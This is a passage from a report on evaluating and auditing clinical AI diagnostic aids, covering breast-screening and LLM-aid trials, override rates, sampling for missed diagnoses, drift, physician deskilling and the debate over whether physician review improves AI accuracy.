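The main outcome should also not depend on what the tool finds. If researchers count only the cancers that each group's radiologists detect, a tool that causes overdiagnosis will appear to do well. By contrast, a cancer that a woman notices as a lump a year after a normal mammogram will be recorded in the cancer registry regardless of the software's score.

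### How the MASAI trial worked

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

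The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to display these marks only at the end of their reading. They were supposed to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

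Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to create a "beneficial bias" that would make them more suspicious of high-scoring mammograms and less inclined to recall women with low scores. But if a score is wrongly low, the same bias makes a miss more likely.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, so contamination was possible. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Few women received the wrong pathway, however. Because of software failures, 342 of the 53,052 women assigned to AI-supported screening had ordinary double reading instead.

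### Interval cancers and the final results

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grow after the mammogram or are invisible on it, so not all are reading errors. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a reproduction of The Lancet's press release, cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

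Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier results on detection and workload.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
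| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the 20% margin, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, and it required 44% fewer readings. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. According to the press release, it "reduces" them by 12%, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly notes that the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

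The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but overdiagnosis can also raise sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total, including interval cancers, and overdiagnosed cancers add to both numbers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have given the groups about the same number. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference of 65.

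Chance may explain part of this gap. The rest consists of cancers that screening found earlier, as it is meant to, and cancers that would never have caused harm. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, sensitivity without them would be 76.9%, and less than half of the improvement would remain.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, versus 6 in the comparison group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the software found cancers early, radiologists should later find correspondingly more in the comparison group.

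### Did the radiologists improve with practice?

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was higher in the full trial, at 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest this was because the radiologists had become used to the software and perhaps trusted it more after learning which of the women they recalled had cancer.

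Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones leaves roughly 94 cancers detected with the software and 59 in the comparison group among the last 26,000 women, a ratio of about 1.6. This fits the explanation that practice mattered, but the numbers are so small that the change could be due to chance, and part of it comes from a lower detection rate in the comparison group. If practice did matter, a hospital that evaluates the software in its first few months could underestimate the benefit.

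### What the radiologists and the software each decided

The software placed 655 mammograms in the extra-high-risk category, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women despite the instruction to recall them by default. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%. Their review therefore spared many healthy women further tests, though these figures don't show how many of the women they didn't recall had cancer.

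However, the software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. About 48,900 mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader because of their score. That reader could recall the woman or ask for a meeting, but if the reader saw nothing wrong, no second radiologist would check the mammogram. Interval cancers are a suitable outcome for this pathway because they include the cancers that both the software and the single reader missed.

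MASAI supports using this software in the way it was tested, with similarly experienced radiologists. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and all but two had over five years of experience. The trial compared two complete pathways, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the choice of cases for double reading. It also covered only one round of screening. It did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

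Other ways of using AI in breast screening need their own evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the pathway found 4% more cancers. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, radiologists reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it. The review averages the results of the three studies but advises against using the average because the studies addressed different questions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* examines the use of Transpara to add a third reading to the usual two, so a hospital that adopted this arrangement could not expect MASAI's reduction in workload.

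### A randomised trial of an LLM aid in Kenya

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and make the final decision as a physician would elsewhere. During the visit, a tool called AI Consult automatically sends the officer's notes to an OpenAI language model and displays its advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The officer may ignore the advice.

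In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had access to an AI tool. The study measured the quality of care, so it does not show whether patients recovered better.

In a randomised trial published in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. The analysis covered 9,347 patients at 16 clinics. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group. Family physicians then judged each reported failure without seeing the tool's advice.

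| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and every interval in the table includes 1. The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favours it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinical officers. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other at one clinic, and 90 and 585 at another. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a possible benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence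 that the tool helps.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 32,000 patients under similar assumptions. The researchers estimate the tool's effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on rare outcomes such as death and hospital admission.

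The tool improved the officers' notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Neither antibiotic use nor blood pressure diagnoses clearly changed, which is consistent with this.

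Under-reliance may also have limited the benefit. Experts reviewed the advice accompanying 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28.4% of cases. Requiring officers to follow the advice might have changed more outcomes, but the trial would then have tested a system in which officers did not make the final decision.

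The outcome may miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A missed heart defect might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there may have been less room to improve care there than at other clinics.

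Contamination between the groups could also have hidden some of the effect. The officers worked in separate rooms, and only those in the AI group had access to the tool through their own logins, but they shared clinics and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access.

### Judging whether a trial applies locally

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. She calls the bar for starting "rather low" because in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. The rest of the region's pathway may still differ from the trial's, so an auditor should compare the two on each feature that could have affected the trial's result.

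| Feature | In MASAI | What to check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Two radiologists read every mammogram | How many read each one now |
| What the tool controls | The number of readers | Whether the same scores lead to one or two readings |
| When the output appears | Score from the start, marks at the end | Display settings, and the order radiologists actually follow |
| Readers | Mostly experienced, with high volumes | Experience and yearly volume, including temporary staff |
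| Software | Transpara version 1.7.0; 7.2% of mammograms scored 10 | Installed version; share of local mammograms that score 10 |
| Equipment | Mammography machines from one manufacturer | Make and model |
| Patients | Aged 40 to 80, mostly screened every 1.5 to 2 years | Age, screening interval and cancer rate |
| Decisions after reading | Optional meeting for difficult cases; about 2% of women recalled | Rules for meetings and recalls; local recall rate |
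| Follow-up | Interval cancers over two years | Whether the hospital can obtain cancer registry data |

An important difference is the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. Wendie Berg and Amy Patel, interviewed in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), point out that in the United States it is usually one. A clinic that works this way has no second reading to eliminate, and MASAI did not compare AI-supported screening with a single radiologist working alone. Testing the software on the clinic's past mammograms would not provide that comparison.

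Testing the software on past mammograms is more useful if the main difference is the make of the mammography machine. The auditor can check how many mammograms score 10 and how many known cancers score lower. The same test is necessary after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The update might improve care by sending more cancers to two readers, but the pathway would no longer be exactly the one in the trial.

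The model in an LLM aid is likely to change even sooner. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time, and a clinic installing a similar aid now would probably use a newer model than GPT-4o. Better advice might improve outcomes, but only if clinicians act on it, so the auditor also needs to compare how often local clinicians follow correct advice.

If an important feature does not match the trial, a hospital can change its workflow to match or run a reader study of the difference. A network with many clinics could also introduce the tool one clinic at a time, in random order, and compare the clinics using it with those still waiting. It would have to choose the outcome and collect baseline data before the first clinic starts.

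## Auditing the tool in daily use

Once a hospital starts using a diagnostic aid, the software, the patients and the physicians' habits all change, so earlier test results gradually go out of date. Daily use produces far more cases than any experiment, but they are harder to interpret because nobody has confirmed most of the diagnoses, and physicians have usually seen the tool's output before recording their own opinion. An auditor can partly overcome both problems if the hospital keeps the right records from the first day.

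### What to log

The hospital should log every case it sends to the tool, including those in which the tool raised no flag or failed to run.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and settings | Separate results from before and after a change |
| Output, including the score behind a flag | Find cases just below the threshold and test other thresholds |
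| What appeared on the physician's screen, and when | Check whether she saw the output, and at what point |
| Her judgement before seeing the output | Find out whether the tool changed her mind |
| Her final decision | Count overrides |
| When she opened the case, viewed the output and signed | Estimate how long she spent on her review |
| The later diagnosis, and how physicians established it | Find out who was right |

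*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) links patient records to the software maker's logs for a clot detector that a large US health system installed at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the reading queue, but for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. An auditor who read only the written procedure might have concluded that the software shortened waits.

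The logs also omitted the radiologist's opinion before the alert. They recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the suspicious image, but the recorded time was always one minute, probably because of rounding, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone looked. The researchers had to match 889 combinations of names and identifiers to 843 people, which a hospital can avoid by using the same staff and scan numbers in every system.

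An LLM-based tool needs a fuller log because one answer may depend on many intermediate steps. The model's written explanation is a poor substitute, since it may leave out the finding that led to the decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that logs each question it answers, the patient information it had at that point, the probability it gave each option and the rule it used to choose an action from those probabilities. A reviewer can remove one test result and run the case again. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme results, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports did not change it. They also traced each of the system's four confident errors to a single imaging report. The system correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions,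 compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for agents that reason in text, so a hospital might give up some accuracy for a better record.

The hospital should keep the logs until it can learn each patient's later diagnosis. The European minimum of six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

### Override rates in the lung-clot study

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues analysed 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Of these, 62,915 came after the sites installed the software.

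| Share of scans with the software | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Software found nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

On average, radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found nothing and 84% of the time when it flagged a clot. The diagnoses come from the radiologists' own reports, so these figures don't measure accuracy, and nobody knows how many of the accepted flags were right.

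In the first year after installation, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the software found nothing, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Experience did not clearly explain the difference, and rejections were not significantly rarer at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%).

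An auditor also can't tell from the override rate alone how physicians use the tool, because opposite habits can produce the same rate. Radiologists who rarely inspected the flagged image (in about 8% of alerts) and those who inspected it most often (about 45%) both accepted about 81% of flags. Those in between (about 26%) accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the second examined the software's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

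Mortality was roughly unchanged, at about 5% after 30 days and 12% after a year. This makes a large harm less likely but is little evidence about smaller ones. Many of these patients die of other causes. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients before and after installation were not directly comparable.

### Have physicians learned, or stopped checking?

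The override rate may fall because radiologists have learned which flags to trust, or because they defer to the tool more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, and add that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability. The mix of radiologists and sites also changed over the years, which could change the average override rate even if no individual radiologist's behavior did.

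Suppose that every 100 flags include 85 real clots and 15 false alarms. Radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | False alarms rejected (of 15) | Real clots rejected (of 85) | Flags rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13 | 17 | 30 | 19 |
| Second year, after learning | 11 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Second year, with more deference | 5 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

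The override rate is the same in both second-year rows. When radiologists defer more, they make slightly fewer wrong decisions than in the first year, because most flags are right. But they also accept 10 of the 15 false alarms instead of 2, so their review protects much less against this kind of error.

To tell the two apart, an auditor needs independent diagnoses for a sample of the flags that radiologists accepted and rejected each year, preferably the same radiologists throughout. Radiologists who have learned should still reject most false alarms. The auditor could also check this under more controlled conditions by repeating a seeded-error test each year.

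The auditor should check whether the hospital tells radiologists which flags were right, because they can't learn from experience without that feedback. If they don't receive it and, according to the logs, open the flagged images less often each year, growing deference is a more likely explanation for a fall in rejections than learning. The auditor should also run the old and new versions of the software on the same scans, because an update that removed false alarms would also reduce rejections.

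### Sampling the cases in which everyone agreed

Reviewing disagreements between the physician and the tool is efficient because, on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. In the lung-clot study, disagreements made up only 3.3% of scans. But if both miss a clot, there is no disagreement to review. Amoei and colleagues warn against trying to maximise agreement, because it may mean that both are right or that both are wrong.

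To look for shared misses, the auditor can draw a random sample of scans on which neither the software nor the radiologist found a clot, and have a second radiologist read them again. Suppose she reads 300 and finds no missed clots. If the true miss rate among such scans were *p*, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding no missed clots in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. If the second radiologist finds one missed clot, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if there are two, to about 2.1%.

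These limits assume that the second radiologist finds every clot. If she would find only 80% of those that the first reader and the software both missed, a sample of 300 in which she finds none shows only that the rate is below about 1.25%.

Even a 1% miss rate may be too high among scans on which both the software and the radiologist report nothing. In the worked example of 1,000 patients, there are about 740 such scans if radiologists find 9 of the 18 clots that the software misses. A 1% miss rate would mean about 7 missed clots, or 5% of all patients who have one. The lung-clot study contains about 55,000 such scans, so the same rate would mean about 550 missed clots, compared with roughly 6,400 that radiologists reported. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 of these scans and find no misses.

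The auditor can find more errors with the same effort by sampling heavily where shared misses are most likely, such as among scans that scored just below the threshold. But those scans then need less weight in the overall estimate. Suppose 100 of the 740 scans scored just below the threshold. The auditor reviews 80 of these and finds 4 missed clots, then reviews 160 of the other 640 and finds 1. The estimated total is:

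4 × (100/80) + 1 × (640/160) = 5 + 4 = 9 missed clots, or 1.2% of the 740

Simply dividing the 5 missed clots by the 240 reviewed scans would give 2.1%, which is much too high.

The auditor should also sample cases in which the physician and the tool both found a clot. If both are wrong, the patient takes blood thinners unnecessarily, and unlike a missed clot, the error may never lead to a second scan.

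### How the tool contaminates its own audit

Hospitals often treat the radiologist's final report as the correct diagnosis. When she reads scans with the software, its errors can enter her report and then count as correct. Suppose radiologists in the worked example accept 60 of the 119 false alarms, find 9 of the 18 clots the software missed, and make no other errors.

| Measure of the software | Scored against the true diagnosis | Scored against the radiologists' reports |
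|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88% | 96% |
| Specificity | 86% | 93% |
| Share of flags that are right | 53% | 76% |

The more the radiologists defer to the software, the more accurate it appears. If they copied every flag, it would score 100% on all three measures.

Follow-up tests can also bias an audit, because physicians order them mainly for patients they already have doubts about. In the lung-clot study, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. The share was 9.4% when only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, and 3.5% when neither the radiologist nor the software had found one. A clot that both had missed would usually be found only if the patient became ill enough to return, perhaps to a different hospital.

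Later scans do not always show who was right either. Of the patients diagnosed only by the radiologist and later scanned again, 54% had no clot on the second scan according to both the radiologist and the tool. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but the clot could also have dissolved during treatment. The percentages imply that this group contained only 48 patients.

Treatment causes a similar problem for risk scores. If a sepsis alert is correct and early antibiotics stop the infection from worsening, the alert may look like a false alarm. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which clinicians act on a sepsis prediction and the resulting data reinforce the model's bias. Retraining on those data could make the model worse.

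An auditor can reduce contamination in three ways:

- **Blinded second reading.** A second radiologist reads a random sample with the images and clinical history, but without the software's marks, the first report or the scan's priority in the queue.
- **Independent follow-up.** The auditor collects evidence that does not depend on the software, such as tissue samples, cancer registry entries and later admissions to any hospital. She should look for it in every sampled patient, flagged or not.
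- **Cases without the tool.** The hospital hides the output for a random sample of cases or on randomly chosen days, and compares the results with those from ordinary use.

Hiding the tool's output could deprive patients of a useful warning. A hospital can instead delay the output in a random sample of cases until the physician has recorded her own opinion. Each patient still benefits from the tool, but the delay makes this method unsuitable for urgent alerts, and the physician may read less carefully if she knows she will see the output afterward.

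### Changes in the software, patients and workload

Al-Horani and Tadesse distinguish dataset drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. New laboratory equipment can cause dataset drift, and new treatment guidelines can cause concept drift. Retraining can also make a model lose abilities, such as recognising a rare tumour.

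Al-Horani and Tadesse propose numerical triggers for a review, including a drop of more than 5% in the AUC. They also use the population stability index, which measures how much the mix of cases has changed:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A value above 0.1 calls for investigation and one above 0.2 for retraining. In the lung-clot study, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the share from elsewhere fell from 44% to 25%:

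0.19 × ln(0.75/0.56) + (−0.19) × ln(0.25/0.44) ≈ 0.16

Under this proposal, that change alone would justify an investigation. It would not show whether the software had become less accurate.

The AUC trigger could miss a serious problem. The hip-fracture model's AUC fell by only 1.4% at Stanford, too little to trigger a review, even though the model missed a quarter of the fractures there. A hospital should therefore also set triggers for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it uses. Al-Horani and Tadesse advise hospitals to adjust the limits to their own patients and risk tolerance.

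An update can also make software more accurate but less useful to its physicians. Suppose an old version is wrong in 75 of 1,000 cases, and the physicians make the same error in 15 of them. A new version is wrong in 65 cases, but the physicians make the same error in 25. Even if the physicians always chose the right answer whenever they disagreed with the software, final errors would rise from 15 to 25. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift and recommend repeating the paired-error counts on samples from practice. They also advise buyers to secure the right to run new versions in silent mode, with the output hidden from physicians, before putting them into use.

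Workload may grow because the hospital expects the software to save time. In the lung-clot study, the average number of lung-clot scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, though changes in staffing may explain part of the increase. The time from order to diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours. That figure includes waiting for the scan and for a radiologist, so it does not show whether radiologists spent less time looking at each scan.

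### Do physicians lose their unaided skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

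In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors worked with it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without AI in roughly the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation.

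| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

If a hospital compared only the last two rows, it would credit the software with finding adenomas in an extra 2.9% of patients. But detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than before installation, although chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may overstate its benefit if using it has made doctors in the comparison group worse at finding adenomas. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology,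 Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used the software.

The main rival explanation is that the centres became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says fatigue or lack of time could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A heavier workload would also help explain why detection stayed below its original level even with the software on. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors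 spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first result is weaker evidence against skill loss than it seems, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost as large a proportional drop as in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas did stay the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

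Later studies have not found a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
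|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI tool was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

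The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the software is removed. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

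The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues. They found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without the software, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. But the software's developers were among the researchers, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion* treats findings like the Polish one as signals that need testing, and Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work the same way in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues.

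In the letter that prompted this reply, which has the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice may be acceptable. If software reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. The loss becomes unsafe when the hospital does not preserve the skills doctors need if the software fails or misleads them. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with AI switched off.

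A hospital can measure skill loss only if it collected a baseline before installing the tool. It would also need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it can monitor a department this way but not an individual doctor. For radiologists, it would need fewer cases if it tested them without the tool on a fixed set of difficult scans, replaced each year with a comparable set.

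### When to repeat the audit and who may pause the tool

A full audit after every small change would be impractical, so the hospital should decide in advance which changes require one and what to test first.

| Change | What to test first |
|---|---|
| New software version, threshold or display | The tool on a fixed set of local cases, then physicians using it |
| New scanner, patient group or source of referrals | The tool on recent local cases |
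| Many more cases per physician, or much shorter reading times | A sample of agreed cases and physicians' response to wrong outputs |
| A marked rise or fall in overrides | Independent diagnoses for accepted and rejected flags |
| More shared errors, or fewer physician errors that the tool catches | The paired-error counts |
| Lower accuracy on days without the tool | Physicians' unaided accuracy, allowing for patients and workload |
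| Serious harm, or an error that someone caught just in time | The case itself and others like it |

Results from small samples fluctuate, so one unusual month should prompt a closer look before a full audit. Serious harm should prompt a full audit right away, because waiting for statistical certainty could expose more patients to the same error.

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, recommend agreeing in advance how results will be escalated to decision-makers. In their framework, technical staff measure bias and a clinical governance body decides what to do about it. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three levels of alert: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate the model and red to return to an earlier version. A hospital can return to an earlier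 version only if the supplier keeps it available, so the hospital should require this in the contract.

Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause the tool and a duty to order a new audit after any material version change or safety signal. At least one of them should be a senior clinician whom staff can reach at night. She should be able to act without the supplier's permission and should not depend on the budget holder who bought the software. Any physician should be able to report a problem to her directly and disregard the tool in the meantime.

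Pausing a tool has its own risks. Without the clot detector, radiologists would read scans in order of arrival or by the referring doctor's stated urgency, and they could miss clots that only the software would have caught. If the hospital has doubled each radiologist's workload or removed a second reader since installing the software, it may not have enough staff to read scans safely without it. Scheduled sessions with the tool switched off let the hospital test its backup plan while the auditor measures physicians' unaided accuracy.

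## Deciding whether the physician's final say works as a safeguard

After the tests, the auditor has to recommend whether the hospital should keep the current arrangement, change how or when physicians review the tool's output, limit the tool to certain types of case, or withdraw it. The auditor can also recommend leaving some cases to physicians who don't see the output, or to the tool alone.

If physicians do better with the tool than without it, the hospital has a reason to use it. But their review is a safeguard only if they also do better with the tool than it would do alone. A tool can help physicians even while their review makes its answers worse. How often this happens has been publicly disputed since August 2026.

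### The argument that review lowers accuracy

That month the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Their argument covers five cognitive tasks. The evidence below comes from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

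| Task | Result for the AI | Result for physicians | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 97% favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint (Google's AMIE) | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% of 377 complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% of a 302-case subset | Case records |
| Choosing tests | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19% lower cost (a Microsoft system) | No access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet | 56 difficult cases |
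| Prescribing | Appropriate treatment in 90% of cases (AMIE) | 37% | Simulated consultations |
| Managing chronic disease | Best insulin dose reached in a median of 15 days (a voice assistant) | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

In every row, the physicians worked without the AI. The table suggests that AI can outperform physicians, but it doesn't show that physicians make the AI's answers worse when they review them. For that claim, Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2024 trial of GPT-4. They also offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, which appears in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among experts. The other is that physicians who use AI regularly may lose the skills they need to check it.

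They also cite chess, where programs alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs by 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a chess player and a program see the same board, while a physician may know things about the patient that the software does not.

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. By their account, the argument does not yet apply to the clot detector.

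Review can start to lower accuracy simply because the tool improves. In the paired-error example, the tool is wrong in 7.5% of cases. A physician who corrects 60% of her own errors with its help, and adopts 10% of the errors that only the tool makes, is wrong in 5.3%. Suppose a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, and she also gets half of those wrong on her own. She is still wrong in 9.5% of cases without the tool, and if her habits stay the same, her error rate with it is:

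1 + 8.5 × (1 − 0.6) + 1 × 0.1 = 4.5%

Her patients are better off than they were with the old version, but she now makes more than twice as many errors as the tool alone. To match the tool, she would have to correct about 89% of the errors that only she makes.

### What the meta-analyses compare

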